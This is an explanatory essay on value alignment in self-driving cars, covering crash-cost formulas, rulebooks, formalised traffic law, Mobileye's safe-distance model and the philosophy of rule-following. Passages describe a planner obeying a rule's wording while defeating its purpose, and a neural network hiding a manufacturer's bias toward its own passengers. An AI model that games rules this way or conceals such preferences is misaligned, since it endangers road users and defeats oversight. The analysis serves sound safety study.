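# Value alignment and the interpretation of moral rules in self-driving cars

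## How a self-driving car's values and rules can go wrong

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and self-driving cars are those at levels 3 to 5. At level 3, the car performs every driving task, but a person must occasionally take back control (Lim and Taeihagh, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, 2019). At levels 4 and 5, it needs no human help.

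Driving puts other people at risk, and human drivers decide how much risk is acceptable mostly without thinking about it. In a self-driving car, software that engineers wrote or trained beforehand makes that decision. Since about 2014, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have argued over how to build it. Much of the argument concerns value alignment, which means making a machine's goals and behaviour agree with people's values. According to Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values*, programmers can write the goals in explicitly or let a neural network learn them, and a car's goals would probably reflect local law and culture, including customs such as pulling over for an ambulance. The article also describes even the choice of whose values to build in as hard.

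Alignment can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. The machine's goals may differ from what people value, a difference called the value gap. Or the goal may be good, but the machine may follow the wording of the rule that expresses it in a way the rule's writers would reject. Badea and Artus (2021) named this second failure the interpretation problem in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*.

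*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives a clear example of a value gap, in which a car correctly applies a precise rule that serves the wrong value. Suppose engineers instruct a car to minimise the cost of a crash in dollars, using the insurance industry's damage estimates. If the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will steer for the one wearing a helmet, because that rider will probably suffer less. If it must hit one of two cars, it will hit the cheaper one or, where injury is likely, the one with the better safety rating. The rule therefore makes people more likely to be hit because they paid for protection.

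The rule "do not harm other human beings" has a decent value behind it, but Badea and Artus point out that somebody must first define "harm". Even with a good definition, the machine must recognise harm in situations that nobody foresaw, including kinds of harm that new technology creates. For example, the rule doesn't specify whether a close pass that frightens a cyclist but touches nobody counts as harm.

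These failures need different repairs. More precise wording would not fix the case of the helmeted rider, because the rule was already precise. In the cyclist's case, everyone may agree that harm is bad, but that doesn't settle how the car should judge the close pass.

Badea and Artus divide a moral machine's errors into mistakes of intention, which concern what it ought to aim at or avoid, and instrumental mistakes, which concern the facts. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian makes an instrumental mistake. The value gap and the interpretation problem both lead to mistakes of intention, which a better camera would not fix.

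### From sensors to steering

Engineers commonly divide the driving software into three jobs. Perception interprets the present scene, prediction forecasts how it will change, and planning chooses turns, acceleration and steering. This list comes from the conference organiser AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by a researcher at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Lim and Taeihagh break planning down further. Mission planning picks the route, behavioural planning picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and motion planning works out the steps of that manoeuvre. Control software then turns the chosen path into a steering angle and a speed.

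Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current system. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of objects and their meaning. A second component, a model that links images with language, handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Separate onboard software then checks those paths.

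The planner is the software that compares possible paths and picks one. In the textbook version, it scores each path with a formula called a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. The formula might add points for passing close to an obstacle, braking hard and arriving late. Somebody has to decide how much each of these counts relative to the others. For example, they must decide how many seconds of delay an extra half-metre of room for a cyclist is worth, which no sensor can measure. A learning system requires the same decisions in its reward function, the score that training pushes as high as possible. Waymo trains its driving software partly this way, in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what it does.

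Self-driving cars face moral questions well before anything goes wrong. According to Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), even simple manoeuvres require the car to determine whether the risk to itself and to others is acceptable. A car's behaviour can also reflect values that nobody chose. Lim and Taeihagh warn that an algorithm can pick up correlations in its data with a pedestrian's age, gender or physical health, and can then expose some groups to more risk than others.

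### Why a faultless car still crashes

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, wrote his paper on crashes when Google's test cars had covered about 435,000 miles, with test drivers ready to step in. He knew of no published research on how a highly automated car ought to crash. He argued that the question would remain even for cars that work perfectly, although many people assumed that better sensors and algorithms would make it go away.

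A self-driving car may be stopped at a traffic light with other vehicles on every side when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even if the car knows everything about its surroundings and reacts at once, the truck will still hit something. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every path the car could take leads to a collision. A planner can check that its path never leads into such a state, but the check relies on forecasts of what others will do, and pedestrians, deer and human drivers do not always behave as forecast.

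Waymo's cars are not faultless, so their record cannot strictly test this claim, but it gives an idea of how many crashes remain when a car drives very well. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They still had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, or roughly 180 in total, regardless of fault. Of these, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, the type in Goodall's example. The figures are the company's own, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

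Goodall then argues that a human driver who is about to crash decides on the spot, under stress and with a narrow field of view, while the computer follows logic that a programmer developed months or years earlier. This makes no moral difference when the car can avoid the crash, because it takes the safest path. But in a crash dilemma, where every available path harms someone, that earlier logic determines who is harmed.

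Even when a car learns how to drive, the decision about how it should respond to an emergency is made before the drive. Nobody at Waymo writes out each response line by line, but people choose the rewards, penalties and training scenes in advance. It has become harder to say who made the decision.

### The bus on the bridge

To show what such a decision involves, Goodall adapts a case from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car has three paths:

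- It can veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash that involves no other vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which produces a moderate crash between the two.
- It can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it does not swing back, the two meet at the corners, and this small offset crash carries a greater risk of injury than the head-on one.

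Goodall proposes what he calls a primitive formula for comparing them:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X)

X is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, and x is any one of them. P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path, and s(x) is its severity. The cost function f multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds up the products. The planner takes the path with the lowest total.

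The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. Leaving the bridge has a severity of 50 and the head-on crash a severity of 40, and each is certain if the car takes that path. Squeezing past has an 80% chance of a crash and a 20% chance of no harm. The last two columns repeat the calculation with one number changed.

| Path | Chance of a crash | Severity | Score | Changed severity | New score |
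|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 100% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 80% | 60 | 48 | 45 | 36 |

When the offset crash is rated at a severity of 60, squeezing past scores 48 and the car chooses the head-on crash. When it is rated at 45, squeezing past scores 36 and the car tries the gap. The car's choice switches at a severity of 50. The bus has the same speed and position in both runs and the same injuries would follow, so the only difference is that someone judged those injuries less bad in the second run.

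Re-rating a single crash in isolation may be unrealistic, so suppose a programmer instead counts all severe crashes at three-quarters of their former weight and leaves moderate ones unchanged. The score for leaving the bridge then drops to 37.5, squeezing past drops to 36 and the head-on crash stays at 40, so the car still tries to squeeze past.

A factual error can have the same effect. If the severity stays at 60 but the prediction software puts the chance of a crash at 60% when it is really 80%, the score is again 36. An investigator who had only the final score could not tell a factual error from a value judgment, so the severities and probabilities would have to be recorded separately.

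Goodall regards estimating the probabilities as the hardest part technically and defining the severity function, s, as the hardest part morally. He concedes that combining death, injury and property damage into one number is problematic, but sees no alternative, because the car cannot compare the paths without some ethical guidance. He wants the algorithm to allow for its confidence in its estimates, for instance when sensor data are poor, but the formula has no term for confidence. Defining s also requires deciding whether an empty bus should count for less than a bus with three passengers, and whether it matters if those passengers are children.

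The bridge is an example of what philosophers call the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where one man is. She asked why we say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man, when most of us would be appalled by a judge who frames an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob.

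In the tram case, death is certain on either track, although Foot remarked that in real life the man might cling to a foothold on the side of the tunnel. For a self-driving car, that uncertainty is most of the problem. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, warned that the trolley problem could marginalise the whole field if the public saw it as the only ethical question about these cars. He used examples that involve crash risk and uncertainty, which are closer to ordinary driving.

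### Putting morals into software

Goodall's last claim is that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. The candidate methods come from the three main approaches in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) introduces these approaches with one example, in which someone ought to help a person in need.

Consequentialism judges an act by its results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, recommends helping because that will maximise well-being.

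In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right or wrong depending on whether it follows a moral rule. On this view, people should help others because a rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by" requires it.

Virtue ethics starts from character, so the reason to help someone is that it would be charitable or benevolent. Practical wisdom is central to virtue ethics. It is the ability, gained through experience, to see what matters in a particular situation.

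Duty-based ethics appeals to engineers because computers are good at following rules. Goodall tests it using a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics rewritten for cars. Under these laws, an automated vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the law against harm. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other duties.

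Read literally, Asimov's First Law forbids a self-driving car from braking hard, even to avoid a collision, because a sudden stop can give the passengers whiplash. But the law also forbids letting them come to harm through inaction, so the car can't simply not brake. A car that followed the law literally might never shift into gear, since leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring somebody. This is a pure case of the interpretation problem, because the value is right but the car applies it in an absurd way that no reader of Asimov would think he meant. Goodall notes that Asimov devised the laws as a literary device to show how such a system fails.

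An engineer might naturally add a clause that permits whiplash when it prevents something worse, but would then have to define "worse", then the terms in that definition, and so on. Goodall considers the task somewhat futile, because cars will keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs, and because someone would need absolute moral authority to decide the right answer for every situation on the road. The whiplash example doesn't prove this, because Asimov's three laws are very vague, and their failure does not show that a long and careful rulebook must fail too. Some philosophers argue that any rulebook must fail because no rule can specify how to apply it in every case, but Goodall does not rely on their argument.

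Consequentialism, by contrast, gives the car a definite answer, but the answer may be repellent, as with the helmeted motorcyclist. Goodall finds other examples in crash statistics. When two drivers of similar age collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man, and a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as a driver of 20. A car with facial recognition could therefore reduce expected deaths by choosing to hit young men, which Goodall expects many people would find disturbing.

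If people cannot state their morals, perhaps a machine can learn them from examples, much as translation software improved once programmers stopped writing out the rules of grammar. Goodall worries that the machine would learn what people do rather than what they believe is right. A driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network trained on such recordings would learn to do the same. Neural networks are also hard to inspect, so a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in one, and only long-run crash statistics would expose it. Manufacturers have a motive to build in that preference, since few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them for a stranger.

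His own proposal combines these methods in three phases:

1. **Rules.** Developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists agree on an open set of principles: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. A separate safety metric breaks ties. Where the rules conflict or run out, the car brakes and evades.
2. **Learning within the rules.** A neural network studies simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes, and people score the possible responses as more or less ethical, with no clock running. The rules from phase 1 stay in force as a boundary.
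3. **Explanation.** The system gives its reasons in ordinary language, so that people can find out why it acted as it did and correct it.

Goodall called the phases theoretical and said the software for phase 2 did not yet exist. Waymo's present design has a similar outline, with a learned driver and a separate layer that checks its output. However, that layer verifies the car's trajectory, while the boundary Goodall proposed was a set of moral principles.

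Phase 1 matters most, because it constrains everything the network learns later. It assumes that people agree on the principles. Researchers have since tried to find out whether they do, most famously with the Moral Machine, an online survey about crash dilemmas. Phase 1 also assumes that a programmer can turn the principles into code. The word "vulnerable" poses the same problem as "harm". A pedestrian is plainly vulnerable, but it is less clear how to classify a motorcyclist in a helmet or a passenger in a small old car with a poor safety rating. A planner needs a number for how vulnerable each of them is before it can score a path.

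## The view that rules can be made precise enough for software

Many engineers think that since software needs a number for a word such as "vulnerable", people should choose that number openly and carefully. They see vagueness as a flaw in how people have written the rules of the road, and they propose to remove it by formal specification, which means stating each rule in mathematics or logic. Any person or computer that applies a formal rule to the same facts must reach the same answer.

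The best argument for this view is that the car will behave in some exact way however vague the rule is. If a traffic code requires "sufficient" room for cyclists without giving a figure, the car will still pass each cyclist at a particular distance, which an engineer chose or a neural network learned from its training data. A vague rule therefore means that the exact behavior is set in the software, where few people can see it.

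Traffic is also a promising place to start. Drivers have to predict each other at speed, so lawmakers have already written most traffic rules, such as who gives way at a junction, in concrete terms.

Exact rules make proof possible too. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argued that it is infeasible to show that a car is safe enough through test mileage. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that rate would take a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 mph. Waymo's cars have driven less than 1% of that distance. Even after thirty billion miles, a car that causes one fatal accident per billion hours would have at least a 13%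 chance of having caused none. Any change to the planning software would also mean starting the test again.

The thousandfold target is their own assumption. By the same figures, a comparison with human drivers takes about 30 million miles, and Waymo has driven nine times that. But unlike any amount of driving, a proof covers situations the car has not yet encountered, as long as its assumptions hold there.

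### Rules that can give way

Formal methods usually give a yes-or-no answer on whether a system meets its specification. But a car often cannot follow every rule at once, so its software also needs a way to determine which violation is least bad. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a format for this that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook includes a measure of how badly the car has broken each rule, and a priority order that determines which rule to break when rules conflict.

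Mathematically, a rule is a function r that assigns a non-negative number r(x) to each possible course of events x, including the movements of everyone nearby. Zero means that the car kept the rule completely. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest measure would return 1 for any speeding, but then a car that had to speed up briefly to escape a danger would have no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. On the second measure, two seconds with a peak of 50 km/h score 10, and ten seconds with a peak of 60 km/h score 150.

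They suggest measuring harm to people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This settles the earlier question about the close pass that frightens a cyclist but touches nobody. The pass transfers no energy, so it does not count as harm and needs a separate rule about clearance. The measure is exact, but it may still be the wrong one, because the same energy gets the same score whether it hits a small child or an adult, even though it can do more damage to the child.

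Once developers have ranked all the rules, the planner can compare two paths by finding the highest-ranked rule that one path breaks more than the other. It then picks the path that breaks that rule less, regardless of any lower-ranked rules.

Suppose a van has parked in the car's lane on a road with a solid centre line. Censi and colleagues work through a similar case with four paths and four rules. In the table, 1 means that the path breaks the rule.

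| Path | Blocked by the van | Crosses the line | Too close to the van | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull up behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| Cross the line in a wider arc | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rulebook ranks "do not get blocked" highest and "take a short path" lowest. The rules about the line and the clearance sit between these, with no ranking between the two. Pulling up behind the van ranks below every other path because it alone breaks the top rule. The wider arc ranks below the narrower one because it is longer and no better in any other way. The rulebook does not rank the two remaining options, squeezing past and crossing the line, against each other.

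Censi and colleagues regard this gap as useful, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. Somebody must still fill the gap before the car can drive. If staying inside the line ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past within its lane, and if clearance ranks higher, it crosses the line. When they gave each ranking to the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, it produced the path the ranking implied.

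A real car also needs a rule against collisions, ranked above the other four. Suppose the lane is too narrow to squeeze past the van and another car is coming the other way. Crossing the solid line would break the top rule, so the car waits behind the van and crosses once the road is clear. Developers don't have to program that sequence separately, because it follows from the order of the rules. But if they ranked the rule against crossing a solid line above the rule against getting blocked, the car would wait until the van's driver came back.

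Goodall's formula for the bus on the bridge adds every consideration into a single total, so enough saved time can outweigh a small risk of injury. A rulebook with a strict order and safety at the top prevents this, but it also prevents a large violation of a lower rule from outweighing a small violation of a higher one. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping, one missing centimetre of clearance counts for more than any distance driven on the wrong side of the road. Developers can soften this by giving two rules equal rank and merging them into a weighted sum, but then they have to choose the weights, as with any cost function.

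Making the rules precise enough for software is a large but feasible job. In 2019, nuTonomy's working software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare cases such as "do not scare farm animals".

### Translating the highway code

Many of those 200 rules would come from traffic law, which lawmakers wrote for people. Planning engineers traditionally turned such rules into geometry, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) explains. While a light is red, for example, it can be represented as a wall across the lane, and the planner looks for a path that avoids the wall. This works for speed limits and traffic lights but does not extend well to rules such as those on overtaking, which depend on what several road users do and in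 what order.

Temporal logic can express rules of that kind. It takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (⇒) and adds operators for time, including "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). A simplified rule shows how the translation works:

- **Before:** Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, unless it has just cut in.
- **After:** □((ahead ∧ ¬just_cut_in) ⇒ safe_distance)

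The formula means that, at every moment of the drive, if there is a vehicle ahead and it has not just cut in, the car is at a safe distance from it. The exception has moved into the "if" part, where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* also puts exceptions. A computer can check any recorded or planned drive against the formula.

The word "just" takes more work to translate. Linear temporal logic, the basic version, puts events in order but doesn't measure the time between them. It can require that the car eventually restores a safe distance after another vehicle cuts in, but a car that tailgated for an hour and then dropped back would satisfy that. Metric temporal logic attaches a time limit to the operator. The formula □(cut_in ⇒ ◇[0,3] safe_distance) requires the car to reach a safe distance within three seconds after the other vehicle cuts in. The translator had to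 supply the three-second limit because the original sentence doesn't give one.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* distinguishes codification, which puts a rule into logical form, from concretisation, which defines each term in quantities the car can measure. The formula above codifies the rule but does little to concretise it, because the term "safe_distance" is still vague.

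Researchers have codified a fair number of traffic rules. According to the survey in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues put selected rules for motorways and intersections into temporal logic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes another group's work, which translated three German rules on overtaking, verified them with a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) and used them to monitor a self-driving car, though three rules are only a small part of a highway code.

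Most of this translation has been manual, which is slow. *TR2MTL* (2024) presents a system that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic automatically. But a mistranslated rule looks as exact as a correct one, and the car would follow it even though no lawmaker meant it, so a lawyer would still have to compare each formula with the original. The survey's entries from 2025 go beyond translation. One concerns using digitised traffic rules to guide a car's path, and another uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to help a car comply with them.

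### A formula for a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye took the harder step of assigning numbers to the vague terms. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to drive as a reasonable, careful driver would. It formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that they have not been given. They should be careful where they cannot see far, and they must avoid an accident if they can do it without causing another.

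Under the model, the car should never cause a crash and should leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. It could still be in a crash, since no car could escape the truck in Goodall's traffic light example.

For the first piece of common sense, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask what gap would let the rear car stop in time in the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes until it stops. In slightly simplified notation, the smallest safe gap is:

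d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. In the example below, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
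| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Weakest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, 20 + 1 = 21 metres. By then it is travelling at 22 m/s, and the third term gives its braking distance, 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres. The last term is the front car's braking distance, 20² / 16 = 25 metres, which is subtracted because the rear car can also use that distance to stop. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

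The formula supports a proof that, on these assumptions, the rear car never runs into the vehicle ahead. When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate by no more than a for ρ seconds, after which it must brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Since d leaves room for exactly this response, the car cannot hit the one in front before the danger ends. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked version of the proof for movement along the lane. Its method also extends the proof to the program code, which matters because a programmer could copy a correct formula wrongly.

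The wording is now exact, but the safe gap depends on braking figures that someone chose. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 40.3 metres and the safe gap to about 36 metres. Driving instructors often teach a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. The rule classes that gap as dangerous if the figure is 4 m/s² and safe if it is 6.

The choice also affects how many cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 1,740 with the shorter one. But the shorter gap depends on harder braking. If a car keeps the 36-metre gap and the road turns out to be so wet that it can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 46 km/h.

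The front car's braking figure involves the same kind of choice. The rear car cannot determine how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, and the proof fails if that vehicle brakes harder than b_f. A very high b_f makes this unlikely but also makes the car overly cautious. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and useful driving. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

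### Who writes the numbers

One objection to formal specification is that it hides value judgments inside parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Measurements of tyres or brakes therefore cannot determine where the line should be.

A priority order can also hide a judgment. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave their planner simulated input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so a slower impact. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would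 be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving against the traffic. The new ranking led to a faster impact in order to avoid fault, and many people would want to know who made that choice.

Defenders of formal specification can reply that this supports their view. The ranking fits on one line, and anyone who reads it can object to it. The same preference would be much harder to find in a neural network, as Goodall warned. Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not choose the priorities for safety and liability, and that national or global regulations should set them after an informed public debate.

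In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair asked what EU and German rules would require of a self-driving car in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. They found the existing rules incomplete and so vague that they "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way".

The difficulty is partly that the regulations don't account for how the software works. A self-driving car perceives its surroundings incompletely and predicts them in probabilities. A rule that protects pedestrians doesn't specify what the car should do when it calculates a 30% chance that a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian. A low threshold for braking would cause many sudden stops for shadows and litter bins, while a high one would put more people at risk.

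Sütfeld and colleagues argue that regulators should write rules that software can use. A self-driving car cannot run unless someone turns the legal language into numbers. If regulators do not do this, manufacturers will, and a private company will then have made ethical decisions that affect everyone on the road.

This is persuasive about who should have the authority, but it doesn't show that regulators can do the work. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, makes a similar complaint about a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair also demand that regulation "talk to code". He objects that they only hint at how, and that without an engineer's help their recommendations may not be specific enough to implement. He also warns against assuming that a car that drives well in one operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather it is built for) will drive well in another. A regulator would therefore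 need many braking figures, and would have to revise them as cars and tyres changed.

Even basic terms may need clarifying before rules can be made precise. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines what "safety" and "risk" mean in current regulations for automated driving. An engineer and a regulator can agree that cars must be "safe" while the engineer means a low rate of injury and the regulator means compliance with the law.

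For the public to judge a figure such as "4 m/s²" in a regulation, the regulator has to publish its consequences along with it. Few people who read the figure alone would realise that it affects how many cars a lane can carry and how hard a car may hit the one in front.

### Exceptions, conflicts and cases nobody foresaw

The structure of traffic law also makes it difficult to translate into software. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites Prakken's analysis of Dutch traffic law for the challenges that such rules create. Dutch law is a fair test because most of its traffic rules are concrete and it includes rules for resolving many conflicts between them. Traffic signs override the general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override both. When two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. A programmer could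 copy much of this directly into a rulebook.

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is much harder to translate into temporal logic. It forbids behavior that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. The Act ranks above the detailed regulations, so Article 5 works as an unstated exception to all of them. The "if" part of each translated rule would need the added condition that obeying the rule would not endanger or impede anyone. That condition contains the vague terms that the translation was supposed to remove.

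Google had a similar problem in California. For safety, the company had set an exact limit of 25 mph for its self-driving cars on roads with a 35 mph limit. Police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a queue of traffic behind it. Californian law forbids driving so slowly that it impedes the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation. Google had interpreted "safe" reasonably, but had not accounted for the people behind the car.

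Researchers can handle exceptions that somebody has written down by using defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. A programmer can then add an exception without rewriting the rule. Bhuiyan and colleagues used this method for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and tested it on simulated overtaking manoeuvres. They checked the system's answers against experts' interpretations of the simulations, so the test still depended on human judgement about what the original, less precise rules meant.

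Some vague terms can be made precise more easily than critics suggest. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. "Reasonably possible" has an exact meaning once a regulator fixes a response time and a braking rate. At 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, a car that responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 38.5 metres to stop, so it must stop if it is farther than that from the light. The same decision about braking can settle what "safe distance" means on the motorway.

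*Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes detecting conflicts between rules by converting each one into a timed automaton, a model of states and clocks that a computer can run. Running several automata together could reveal a contradiction before any car encounters it on the road. A rulebook instead ranks the rules, on the assumption that they will conflict.

The rules of RSS never contradict each other, partly because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that a computer can combine. The car works out its proper response to every other vehicle separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. The researchers point out that this would fail if they added a duty to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, because a car that also had a braking vehicle in front of it would have to brake and accelerate at once. So they left that duty out, although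 a considerate driver might well make room in that way.

Unforeseen cases are the most serious difficulty. A rulebook will always produce an answer, since Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as impossible and the planner takes the least bad path. But the quality of that answer depends on what the rules measure. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A rulebook that covered only collisions, clearance and lane-keeping could give the path past the flames a perfect score of zero, because none of its rules measures heat.

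Developers can add a rule about fire. Some philosophers deny that such additions could ever complete the rulebook, but even if they could, they create a practical problem. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing ranking of outcomes only if developers place it below all the others. A rule about driving past flames belongs near the top, where it can overturn choices developers have already tested. They would therefore have to recheck much of the rulebook after each serious surprise on the road.

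## The view that no rule settles its own application

Badea and Artus argue that any rule expressed in symbols is open to infinitely many interpretations, including some that its writers would reject, and that every attempt to build morality into a machine faces this interpretation problem. They therefore think that adding another rule, such as one about fire, could never make a rulebook complete. Their case rests on philosophy and on examples from games and law, and they ran no driving experiment.

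### One rule after another

Suppose a car must leave at least 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist. The rule gives an exact distance, so it isn't vague. But a car that drives half a metre behind the cyclist's back wheel for a mile never overtakes, so it obeys the rule. Whoever wrote the rule wanted cyclists to be safe, and this car has put the cyclist in more danger.

The obvious fix is a second rule about following distance, but that rule would not stop the car from dropping back and sounding its horn until the cyclist gets out of the way. A third rule could forbid intimidating other road users, but someone would then have to define intimidation. A definition based on loudness would still let the car flash its headlights.

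Badea and Artus argue that any rule allows readings that fit its words but defeat its purpose. A second rule for interpreting the first also consists of words or symbols, so it allows such readings too. Adding more rules never solves the problem, because no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They conclude that whatever makes a good driver hang back and wait must come from outside the rules, and they call it values.

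Their example from American football is the flying wedge, a formation in which players packed themselves into a V and charged. The rules had not yet banned it, although it went against the point of the game. This fits their observation that people often don't know what they value until something threatens it.

Badea and Artus find the same thing in tax law. An accountant discovers a scheme that is legal but defeats the aim of the tax, legislators close the gap with a new rule, and the accountant looks for another gap. They believe this contest cannot end. They also think games and laws depend on it, since a game whose rules fixed every move would leave the players nothing to do.

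A self-driving car's planner picks the path with the lowest score, so it can follow the rules and still defeat their purpose without any intent to do so.

### Wittgenstein's paradox

The argument goes back to a paradox that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein set out in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A rule could not determine what anyone should do, because every action would agree with it on some reading. Every action would also conflict with it on some reading, so "agree" and "conflict" would lose their meaning.

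Arithmetic gives the cleanest illustration. A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks a pupil to continue. The pupil should write 12 if the rule is "add 2", but the same five numbers also fit "add 2 as far as 10, then add 4", which gives 14. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains a well-known version by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different operation, "quus":

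x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

On this reading, the right answer to "68 plus 57" is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, so past behaviour cannot show which one was meant. Appealing to a general instruction the person had in mind doesn't help, because the sceptic can give that instruction a deviant reading too.

Test drives raise the same difficulty. If all of a company's test drives took place above freezing, a car that had learned to keep a two-second gap would have the same record as one that had learned to keep a two-second gap above freezing and a half-second gap below it.

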